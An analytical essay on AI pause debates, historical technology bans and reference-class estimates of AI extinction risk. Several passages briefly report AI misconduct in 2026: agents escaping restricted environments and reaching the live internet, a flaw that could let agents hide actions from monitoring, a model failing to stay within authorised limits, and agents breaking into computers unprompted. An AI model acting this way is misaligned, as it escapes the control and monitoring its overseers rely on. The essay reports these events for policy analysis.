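On a looser reading, a technology has been held back if most of those who could use it gave it up for decades. CFCs clearly meet this standard. Chemical weapons do too, since the countries that declared stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed them all by 2023. Biological weapons are a doubtful case, because the Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale for most of the Biological Weapons Convention's first 20 years.

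Whether nuclear weapons count as having been held back depends on the goal. The world has been fairly good at limiting how many countries have them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and more than 60 years later only nine do. But the world hasn't banned them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons, and the two largest powers went on to build tens of thousands of warheads.

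By the loosest standard, restraint works if there is less of the technology than there would otherwise have been. Most of the nine cases probably meet this standard, including nuclear power. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected reactors to supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, but the share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. Regulation was only part of the cause, because demand for electricity also grew more slowly than planners expected. France went on to get most of its electricity from reactors.

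Whether a leaky ban on AI would be good enough depends on how the harm grows. The damage from CFCs depends on the total amount released, so one illegal factory can't undo the Montreal Protocol. If the danger from AI is mostly a growing number of scams and cyberattacks, a leaky ban would still help, but if a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe, the ban might have to be nearly perfect. A developer who broke the ban could also publish the model's weights, which would let everyone else break it too.

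The wording of a ban can also leave gaps. In 1899 several major powers agreed not to use projectiles that spread poison gas. In 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders, and could claim that it hadn't fired any projectiles. A former US official writing for OODA Loop uses the 1899 agreement to argue that a pause on AI would drive research into secrecy. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that this risk is real. But the Soviet Union was violating a treaty that had no inspections, and large data centres are harder to hide than laboratories.

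### Ruling out every counterexample

A commenter also defended the claim in reply to Rob Bensinger's *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), a post from the same debate week that argued for a long pause. The commenter asked whether anyone in the last 150 years had successfully paused a technology even 1% as useful as a nuclear weapon, then argued that none of the candidates qualified. In the commenter's view, CFCs had substitutes, nuclear power had cheaper alternatives, human genetic engineering took too long to produce benefits, nerve gas was a worse weapon than a nuclear bomb, and biological weapons could infect the side that used them.

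Each of these reasons is plausible, but together they make the claim impossible to refute, because the commenter can conclude that any technology people give up wasn't worth much. Grace has some sympathy for this view. She lists nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons as examples of restraint, then adds that maybe they just aren't useful.

Hindsight also makes restrained technologies look worse than they were, because once governments restrict something, companies stop improving it and spend their money on substitutes. It would be fairer to judge these technologies by what people expected of them at the time. By that standard, American nuclear power was a very powerful technology in 1973, when officials thought it would soon supply more than half the country's electricity. Biological weapons were too, since Soviet leaders thought them worth a huge and risky secret programme.

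One reader replied to the commenter with a list of technologies that people had resisted. It includes vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out sooner whether a vaccine works. The trials' value is listed as $1 trillion to $10 trillion, which the reader said was far more than the three big AI companies were worth together at the time. The commenter answered that a vaccine company can't charge close to the full value of its vaccine. He added that human-level AI, unlike faster vaccines, might let one country overthrow another's government.

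That answer suggests a better version of the claim, which is that states won't give up a technology that could give them decisive power over their rivals and has no good substitute. Evidence could refute this version, and the dismissed examples no longer matter much. But it covers very few technologies, perhaps only nuclear weapons and one or two others. If governments had made three serious attempts to ban such technologies, and each had an even chance of success, all three would still fail one time in eight (0.5³), so three failures would be weak evidence that a fourth attempt must fail.

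The count should also leave out technologies that nobody tried to ban. Belrose argues in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that the burden of proof is on those who want a moratorium, since society doesn't pause most new technologies. But hardly anyone tried to pause most of those technologies, so their success is little evidence of what happens when people think a technology could kill them. Belrose's argument still counts against pausing AI without a good reason.

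### Pauses that fail and pauses that never end

Some critics of an AI pause expect it to fail. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes how this could happen. Researchers and chip makers might carry on with other work during the pause, so that developers could build a much more powerful model as soon as it ended. Society would then face one sudden jump instead of a series of smaller steps. The companies that care most about safety are also the most likely to obey, so the pause might only help their less careful rivals.

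Manheim himself shared some of these worries. He doubted that a six-month pause would help, because companies that knew the end date would keep building data centres and collecting training data. He preferred a moratorium without a fixed end, under which a company couldn't be sure that regulators would ever approve its next big model. Bensinger thought even a short pause was worthwhile, because it would give governments more time to act and make a longer pause easier to imagine.

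Others fear that a pause would last too long. Matthew Barnett, whose essay Belrose recommends, estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years under laws with no expiry date. He pointed to Germany, which halted part of its nuclear power for three months after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The halt became part of a plan to close every plant, and the last ones shut in 2023. An AI pause might also last longer than planned, because nobody knows how to prove that a new model is safe.

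Barnett and the commenter who offered the bet can't both be right about what governments would do. If there is a 10% to 50% chance of an AI ban lasting more than a decade, such bans are far from impossible.

However, Barnett also thought an indefinite ban would probably need a global police state, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Its price has halved roughly every two to three years. If a ban made chips 11 times as expensive, about three and a half halvings, or seven to ten years, would cancel the increase. If better training methods also halved the computing a model needed every nine months, as one estimate found for image recognition, the cost of training a given model would return to its pre-ban level in about two years. Governments would then have to watch ordinary computers as well as data centres.

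The calculation assumes that progress continues at its old speed during the ban. Progress would probably slow, since investors would have less reason to pay for better AI chips and researchers would have fewer of them for experiments. Countries have also maintained the treaties on CFCs and nuclear weapons for decades without a world government. But the materials those treaties control don't get much cheaper every year, so a ban on AI might be harder to maintain in its third decade than in its first.

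### Pauses, limited releases and bans

News reports in 2026 often described very different decisions as a slowdown. In a pause, a developer stops some of its work but expects to resume it. A ban forbids something under a binding rule, usually with no end date. In a limited release, the developer finishes a model but controls who can use it. This can keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, but the developer can still use the model to help build the next one.

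| Decision in 2026 | Kind | What it covered | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Pause | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Pause | Training of its most capable models, and running them with access to tools | 11 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved release | The public launch planned for October | Unknown |
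| Anthropic's Mythos | Limited release | Public access, while selected companies could use it | Months |
| US defence department and Mythos | Ban by one customer | The department's own use of the model | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, November | Pause | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

None of these decisions stopped anyone else from building advanced AI. In August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers have to slow down and can't overtake. He noted that the comparison was imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

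OpenAI paused training after its agents escaped. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had also moved resources to safety. After another model gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI paused training again. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found weaknesses that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October.

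The September pause is good evidence that a short stop with a specific purpose can be useful. One of the flaws repaired was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the repairs also helped people outside OpenAI. But the public learned only on 23 October that training had resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't checked this claim.

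Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved, had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave up or postponed the income from that model, which is some evidence against the idea that companies will release any model that is profitable. It kept releasing other models, though. By 23 November, MacRumors (2026) was reporting that GPT-6.2 Sol had reached paying ChatGPT users.

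### Anthropic's pledge and its delay

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). By June it seems to have held that a pause should be collective. According to a Fudan University summary of what appears to be an Anthropic report, a laboratory that stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer, so leading laboratories in several countries should stop together, with a way to check that they have.

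These events fit Monroe's argument well, since a company made a promise and weakened it after meeting competition. Then, on 30 November, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying training of its next model even though its rivals hadn't agreed to do the same.

The delay applies to pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic moved the start from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend). According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and plans to move more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects have continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

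Six weeks is very short compared with most of the cases in the first table. Amodei calls it substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, six weeks of work now produces about as much progress as 12 weeks did then.

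StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) calls the decision a pause. Amodei calls it a delay, and in the same essay describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants companies to slow down enough to make AI safe, while keeping authoritarian states from building it first. So even the company that took the longest of these pauses opposes the kind of moratorium that Manheim wanted.

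Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* questions how much the delay proves. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company decides for itself when the safety work is good enough. It kept releasing products, including new models on 22 September and 9 November. It had also told investors about the delay in October, before its shares went on sale. The post still accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

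In 2023, Bensinger thought a detailed promise from a company such as DeepMind could easily make him 75% confident that it had stopped, but that getting to 95% might be hard. Confidence of 75% may be enough for a six-week delay, but a rival government deciding whether to halt its own research for years would want much better evidence.

The delay may also have cost Anthropic very little. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though a stock-index provider was adding the company that day, which forces some funds to buy. If investors approve of a slower pace, Monroe's argument is weaker, because a company that holds back is at less of a competitive disadvantage. But then the delay is also poor evidence that Anthropic would stop if it had to give up a lot of money.

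### Calls for a slowdown that governments would enforce

Many people inside the companies want something stronger than voluntary pauses. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on the risk that automated research will make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. The statement says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down together. This is a more modest request than asking for a pause, because the tools would only make a pause possible.

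On 12 September the heads of the companies joined in. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. This weakens the claim that nobody with a stake in a profitable technology will ask to slow it down. However, a company gives up nothing by endorsing a slower pace until it has to stop, and each could expect the others to keep going.

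In his November essay, Amodei calls for laws that would require testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability unless safety has improved to match. He also proposes a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much stronger new model to improve the next one. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders responded by proposing a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, to be raised as safety methods improve. The Chinese version of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, notes that OpenAI's leaders didn't explain what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

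So far, the US government has refused to slow AI development. President Trump vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The White House has a plan to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, but a company could still train such a model and use it internally. In September two members of Congress introduced the first bill to pause AI development, which Semafor called largely symbolic.

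Without the government, the companies may not be able to act together even if they want to. Competitors who agree to produce less can break competition law, and a joint slowdown might count as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. The biologists of 1974 didn't have this problem because they weren't selling anything yet.

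## How to choose between classes, and how far the choice moves the estimate

Some people reason from technology as a whole rather than from a narrower class such as weapons or electricity. They argue that technology has mostly been good for people and that those who expected disaster have mostly been wrong, so AI will probably be good too. A forecaster who starts from the extinction of mammoths after humans arrived will be much more pessimistic, because they chose a different historical precedent.

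### How broad should the class be?

Elmore (2023) argues in *The "technology" bucket error* that "technology" is too mixed a group to forecast from. A bucket error means treating separate things as one. The standard example is a girl who bursts into tears when told she has misspelled a word, because she thinks that someone who can't spell can't become a writer. Elmore thinks people make a similar mistake about technology, which includes controlled fire, ploughs, hair clips, computer viruses and glucose monitors. These have so little in common that the success of most of them is poor evidence about the next one. She also thinks people who praise technology's record tend to leave out weapons.

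Elmore adds that AI could just as accurately be called a "weapon" or, once AGI arrives, an "alien mind". She offers these labels to show how much the label affects the prediction, not to forecast from them. Neither makes a good reference class. People build weapons to do harm, but they build most AI for other reasons, and nobody has met an alien mind, so that class has no base rate. Elmore prefers much narrower classes, such as earlier machine-learning models for predicting what new ones will be able to do.

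One commenter replied that "technological progress is good" can still be a sensible rule of thumb, like "lying is bad". Lying is sometimes right, but anyone about to lie should have strong evidence that this is one of those times. The commenter also supported AI safety research and careful regulation. Another commenter pointed out that someone could put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, expect wonderful results otherwise, and still consider the risk far too high.

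These views are compatible, because we can know what usually happens without knowing how bad the exceptions are. Since a bad AI may do harm that people can't undo, whereas they can throw away a bad hair clip, it makes sense to demand less evidence before taking precautions against AI than before giving up on hair clips.

A third commenter made the stronger claim that forecasters must use the broadest class because they know so little about AGI. The commenter argued that more examples make an estimate more accurate, and that nobody can show AGI belongs in a narrower class, such as self-replicating biological weapons, because nobody has an AGI to examine. On this view, a rational forecaster has to use the class of all technology, whose overall effect has been good.

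However, more examples make the average for the class more precise without making the new case more typical of the class. Suppose 3% of 10,000 past drugs damaged patients' livers. Ten of those drugs contained an unusual chemical group, and four of the ten caused the damage. If a new drug contains the same group, its maker should worry about the 40% rate, even though with only ten drugs the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The 3% is far more precise, but it mostly describes other kinds of drug.

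Now suppose the maker doesn't know whether the new drug contains the group, but thinks there is a 20% chance that it does. The estimate should be a weighted average, 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 3% = 10.4%. Using 3% would assume that the new drug is no more likely to contain the group than a drug picked at random from the 10,000, which has a 0.1% chance of containing it.

Using all technology as the reference class for AI makes a similar assumption, that AI is no more likely to be dangerous than an invention picked at random from a list full of things like ploughs and hair clips. But people already know more about AI than that it is an invention. For example, AI agents have broken into computers that nobody told them to attack.

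The commenter compared the decision to build AI to a bone marrow transplant. If the transplant kills 66% of patients but the untreated disease kills all of them, a patient should accept. But a doctor would estimate that 66% from patients who had that transplant, not from all medical treatments, most of which are much safer. The example therefore supports using a narrow class. It also assumes that refusing means certain death. A patient who could safely wait for a better treatment might well refuse.

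### What one set of classes predicted in 2023

In 2023 Freitas-Groff used several reference classes to estimate how dangerous superhuman AGI would be. For each class, he estimated the chance of human extinction, the share of people's resources that AI would come to control, or both. The table gives his estimates for the first 50 years, with his weighted averages and the range behind each average.

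| Class | Chance of extinction | Share of resources that AI would control |
|---|---|---|
| New, more intelligent species | 6.7% (0 to 67%) | 6.0% (almost 0 to 50%) |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0.005% (0 to 0.06%) | No estimate |
| Past inventions | 3.9% (0.6% to 6.3%) | 13.7% (1.3% to 17.8%) |
| Product defects | 2.3% (almost 0 to 58.5%) | No estimate |
| Governments and corporations | No estimate | 20% (4.7% to 50%) |
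| AI systems up to then | 0.07% (0 to 0.1%) | 30.5% (34.3% to 69.3%) |

His range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070 comes from these classes. For the share of resources, the range was 5% to 60%. Control of resources needn't be hostile, since an AI that ran most of the economy exactly as people wanted would also count.

He concluded that worrying about AI doesn't depend on a tiny chance of a huge loss, and that most of the classes don't support a chance of extinction above 50%. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would mean 800,000 expected deaths in a world of eight billion people.

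His central estimates for extinction ran from about 0.03% to 4%. Both ends come from the same classes and differ mainly in how he averaged them. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, because the larger number dominates. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1%. Forecasters often prefer the geometric mean for combining opinions, since it gives "ten times more likely" and "ten times less likely" equal weight. But if one class has a good chance of being the right one and gives 10%, the overall chance can't be as low as 0.1%.

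Freitas-Groff describes the exercise as rough, and it contains some errors. For example, the table gives an average of 30.5% for the share of the economy that AI might run, which is below the lowest estimate that went into it. The figures are a useful record of how someone could reason about the danger in 2023, but they don't measure it.

### Mammoths, recalled cars and governments

Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the class of new intelligent species, because many arguments about AI are about intelligence in general. If more intelligent beings tend to displace others, this should have happened before.

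About half of all species of megafauna, large animals such as mammoths, died out after humans reached them. If humans are the only relevant case, the estimate is 50%. But other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none has wiped out another species. There are eight great ape species including humans, so he divides by eight and gets 6.25%. If the class is all 450 or so primate species, the estimate falls to 0.11%. These estimates differ only because the definition of an intelligent species changes.

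The estimate also depends on which species are counted as the victims. Freitas-Groff also uses a projection that about 16% of all mammal species will die out within a century, which is much lower than the losses among the largest animals. Humans don't closely resemble either group, since they can notice a threat and act together against it, and they are designing the AI themselves. But an AI might be much further ahead of people than people were of mammoths.

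The timescales also differ, since the megafauna took thousands of years to disappear and the forecast covers only 50. Freitas-Groff gives half the weight to the idea that AI would act as slowly as a biological species, in which case the human record implies almost no extinctions in 50 years. The other half goes to the idea that AI would move much faster because it does so many more calculations.

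Governments and corporations are the only superhuman agents that already exist, if many people working together count as one agent. How much they control depends on the measure. American government spending is about 44% of the country's economy, but governments employ only about 18% of workers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, while 99.9% of people are citizens of some state. The comparison with AI is also weak because governments consist of people, and people may hand over resources to them more willingly than to an AI.

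Freitas-Groff had very little data on AI systems themselves. He thought AI systems had killed people in at most a few dozen incidents, and more reasonably fewer than ten, so he had to extrapolate from those to an incident that would kill eight billion. He compared this to fitting a square peg into a round hole. The data also predate the agents of 2026.

The other classes correspond roughly to software, useful technology and military technology. Someone who thinks of AI as software might look at product defects and get 2.3%, while someone who thinks of it as a useful technology might look at past inventions and get 3.9%. The closest class to military technology is biological attacks. Freitas-Groff's yearly figures imply about a 0.01% chance over 50 years that wartime attacks would kill everyone, and about 0.06% for terrorist attacks.

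The military comparison sounds the most alarming but gives the lowest numbers, because the figures for each class measure different things. The figure for products counts serious defects, such as those behind car recalls, and almost none of those could kill everyone. The figure for biological attacks extrapolates from past death tolls to eight billion deaths. The figure for past inventions depends mostly on how many inventions one counts.

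### Counting inventions

No invention has ever caused human extinction. That doesn't show that the chance is zero, any more than three safe flights show that an aircraft can't crash. To turn a clean record into an estimate, Freitas-Groff begins with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, a standard way to represent knowing almost nothing about a rate. If k of n past cases ended in extinction, the estimated chance for the next one is

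(k + 0.5) / (n + 1).

With no cases at all, this gives 50%. With n cases and no extinctions, it gives 0.5/(n + 1). Everything then depends on n, and Freitas-Groff counted in several ways. His published results imply the following numbers of cases:

| What he counted | Cases | Estimate | Rate that would leave a 1% chance of no extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual inventions for which he could imagine a path to catastrophe | 81 | 0.61% | 5.5% |
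| Distinct categories of such inventions | 9 | 5% | 40% |
| Inventions he would have found threatening, judging by how many of today's emerging technologies he does | About 7 | 6.25% | 48% |

The last column shows that a short record can rule out little. If every threatening invention had a 48% chance of ending humanity, people would still have had about a 1% chance of surviving seven of them. The estimate also depends on the starting distribution. With Beta(1, 1), an equally common choice, it is 1/(n + 2), or 11% for seven cases and 1.2% for 81.

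The estimates for individual inventions and for categories are consistent. Suppose the 81 inventions fall evenly into the nine categories, so that each category contains nine. If each invention has a 0.61% chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one of the nine in a category will do so is 1 − (1 − 0.0061)⁹, or about 5.4%, which is close to the 5% estimate for a category. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether AI is one invention or a whole category. The 0.61% figure is the better match for a single new model, and the 5% figure is the better match for every AI system that anyone will build.

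The estimates of 0.61% and 6.25% conflict, since both are meant to be chances for a single invention. They differ because they count different past inventions as ones that would have looked threatening at the time. Adding harmless inventions to the list lowers the estimated danger of AI, even though we have learned nothing new about AI.

The starting estimate still matters after further evidence comes in. Freitas-Groff suggests updating it by thinking in odds. A chance of 6.25% means odds of 1 to 15, and 0.61% means odds of 1 to 163. Suppose new evidence is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. The odds become 10 to 15 and 10 to 163, or chances of 40% and about 6%. Two people who agree about all the evidence on AI can therefore still reach very different estimates because they counted past inventions differently.

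The lack of past human extinctions is also limited as evidence, because anyone who counts them will always count zero, whether the danger was large or small. When people tell Elmore that the world has never ended before, she answers that if it had, nobody would be here to say so. The calculation may therefore make inventions look safer than they were. But it also leaves out evidence of safety, such as the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived, so Freitas-Groff treats the result for inventions as something like an upper limit on the risk.

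### Objections to forecasting from a class

Some critics object mainly to how people use reference classes, rather than to any particular class. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complained in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* that people name a reference class and then treat any further argument as a mistake. A poster called taw had grouped predictions of a technological "singularity" with beliefs in a coming new world, which supposedly had a 0% success rate. The economist Robin Hanson had instead used a class of rare jumps in the speed of growth, such as the arrival of farming and industry, and predicted another jump, after which the economy would double every week or two.

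Yudkowsky offered his own reference class, the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and drew the lesson that predicting business as usual would look foolish. He didn't trust this class much either. He wrote that, whatever happened, someone could say afterwards that AI had turned out to resemble one set of events and not the others.

Yudkowsky accepts that in some cases people should predict from the past record alone. In one experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who made no such plan expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Similarly, a student who always hands in essays a day before the deadline will probably do so again, even if she says this time is different. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from the same barrel, because the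 same student is writing the same sort of essay under the same pressures. He doesn't think farming, industry and self-improving AI are similar enough to treat this way.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent a great deal of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and had not tried to end the discussion. He thought the real issue was whether ideas such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" were reliable enough to support long chains of reasoning, and he suggested looking at how well others had done with them. The challenge is fair, because people who reject reference classes still reason from general ideas, and those ideas may have a worse record. Yudkowsky suggested listing the past events without their labels and asking how much they show about AI. Hanson could do this without giving up his class, though "people started farming and the population grew faster" sounds like weaker evidence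 without the label.

Calling a forecast an "outside view" can make it sound better founded than it is. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “Outside View”*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, lists methods that people had given that name, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a bias by guesswork, and doubting anything that sounds like science fiction. One forecasting model was on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the term involved a reference class. He thought the other methods were benefiting from the good reputation that reference classes had earned in forecasting research.

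He therefore advised people to drop the term and name their method, but he had no objection to reference classes themselves. Naming the method would help in arguments about AI, because someone who says that "on the outside view" AI is just another technology may have a list of technologies in mind, or may only feel that the alternative is strange. In a comment, Yudkowsky predicted that people would start calling everything "reference-class forecasting" instead. Asking to see the list would deal with that too.

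Analogies are even easier to choose for effect. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) objected to comparing training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may seem charming but tear off its owner's face as an adult. He asked why nobody had chosen a golden retriever instead. In his view, the analogy shows that an AI could turn on people, but not that this is likely. He wanted detailed arguments about AI rather than analogies.

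Barnett then described what he expected, stressing that this was a picture and not an argument. AIs would be "born directly into our society", learn human concepts from human data, and fill jobs that people had shaped. Critics answered that this sounded like raising children. One argued that Barnett's "straightforward extrapolation" from present systems was also reasoning by analogy, but a less direct form of it, and that an explicit analogy at least makes its assumptions visible.

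There are reasons for choosing between the chimpanzee and the retriever as an analogy for AI. Breeders selected dogs, but not chimpanzees, for friendliness over many generations. Developers also select AI models for helpful behaviour, which favours the retriever. But breeders could watch how dogs behaved in the homes where they would live, whereas developers test models in situations that may differ from those in which the models are later used. The analogies therefore lead to a question worth investigating, which is whether good behaviour in tests continues outside them.

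A more radical objection is that no reference class suits extinction from AI. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Kapoor and Narayanan, points out that a forecast from past cases is only as good as the similarity between the process that produced them and the one that will produce the new case. The similarity is greatest for coin tosses and a little weaker for car accidents, where an insurer's estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers it compares. It is weaker still for political events, and they think it is far weaker for AI extinction. In their view, the fate of other animals is no evidence about whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

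The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock is more hopeful about predicting unusual events. No country had ever left the euro when people wondered whether Greece would, but forecasters could look at failed negotiations, countries withdrawing from international agreements, or forced changes of currency. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that even an event like Greece leaving the euro is far less unusual than extinction from AI.

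Kapoor and Narayanan accept one way to estimate the chance of an event that nobody has recorded, which is to use a model based on related events. Astronomers, for example, have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how size relates to frequency, so they can work out how often a very large one should occur. Nobody has a comparable model for AI. Without a reference class or a model, Kapoor and Narayanan argue, experts are guessing. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0.25% and 12%. Among the most successful general forecasters, three-quarters gave 1% or less.

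A good record at predicting other things wouldn't settle who is right, because someone who exaggerates every tiny risk can still have an excellent record. Kapoor and Narayanan imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a number below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be reasonably sure that the other forecaster scored better.

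These are strong reasons not to base a law on a figure such as 4%. Kapoor and Narayanan don't object to forecasting as research, but they think a government that limits people's freedom must be able to justify its numbers. However, a government that does nothing also relies on a judgement about the risk, and the objection that nobody can justify an estimate of 10% applies to an estimate of one in a million too.

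Kapoor and Narayanan also forecast from a reference class when they predict that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a class can be good evidence about one outcome and useless for another. Hospitals and factories still have to reorganise their work, so what slowed earlier technologies may slow AI too, but nothing in the history of electricity involves losing control of an agent.

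### Choosing a class

The choice should therefore begin with the outcome being forecast. A forecaster can ask what caused that outcome in past cases, and whether AI has the same cause. Different questions can lead to different classes, as they already do in law, where American tax authorities treat Bitcoin as property and another regulator treats it as a commodity. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues see such borrowed categories as a trap, because each shows part of the subject and hides the rest. Using several categories does cause trouble for companies that face conflicting rules. But a forecaster can reasonably compare AI to hospital computers when predicting what hospitals will buy, and to something else when predicting who will misuse it.

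Splitting the question into steps often helps. For AI to cause extinction through loss of control, someone has to build a very capable system, people have to lose control of it, and the result has to kill everyone. Past progress in machine learning is relevant to the first step, and tests of AI agents may be relevant to the second. The third may have no useful record. A forecaster can then say openly that the estimate for that step is a guess, which would be hidden in a single estimate based on a class such as "technology".

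Next, the forecaster should write down what belongs in the class before looking up how the cases turned out. In the debate on pausing AI, one commenter found a reason to exclude every useful technology that people had held back, and a rule fixed in advance would have made that harder. Everyone already knows that no past invention caused extinction, so the forecaster can't pick those cases without knowing the outcome, and it would be better to have two people apply the rule separately. If one counts seven threatening inventions and the other counts 81, the rule is too vague to support an estimate.

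Researchers can also test a rule for choosing classes on past inventions, even though AI itself arrives only once. They could take 50 of them, such as the refrigerator and the radio, and check whether the rule would have picked a class that predicted each one's effects. To guard against hindsight, they would need to use only what people knew when each invention was new. There would be little reason to use a rule that failed this test, though a rule that passed might still fail for AI.

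Finally, using more than one class helps. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes an interview in which Kahneman was asked whether to predict how a new film will do from the director's earlier films or from other films in the same genre. He suggested looking at several classes, and thought the planning expert Bent Flyvbjerg would give the same advice. If the classes agree, the answer is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think more.

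Agreement between reference classes is only reassuring if the classes are reasonably independent. Freitas-Groff's counts of inventions all draw on the same timeline, so a mistake in it could affect them all. Disagreement can be informative too, as long as the forecaster shows the separate results. A simple average of his five figures for extinction is 2.6%. A reader who thinks the comparison with new species is irrelevant can drop it, which lowers the average to 1.6%. Dropping recalled cars as well lowers it to 1.3%, and dropping past inventions too leaves 0.04%. Anyone who uses these figures to argue for a risk above 1% therefore has to defend at least one of those three comparisons.
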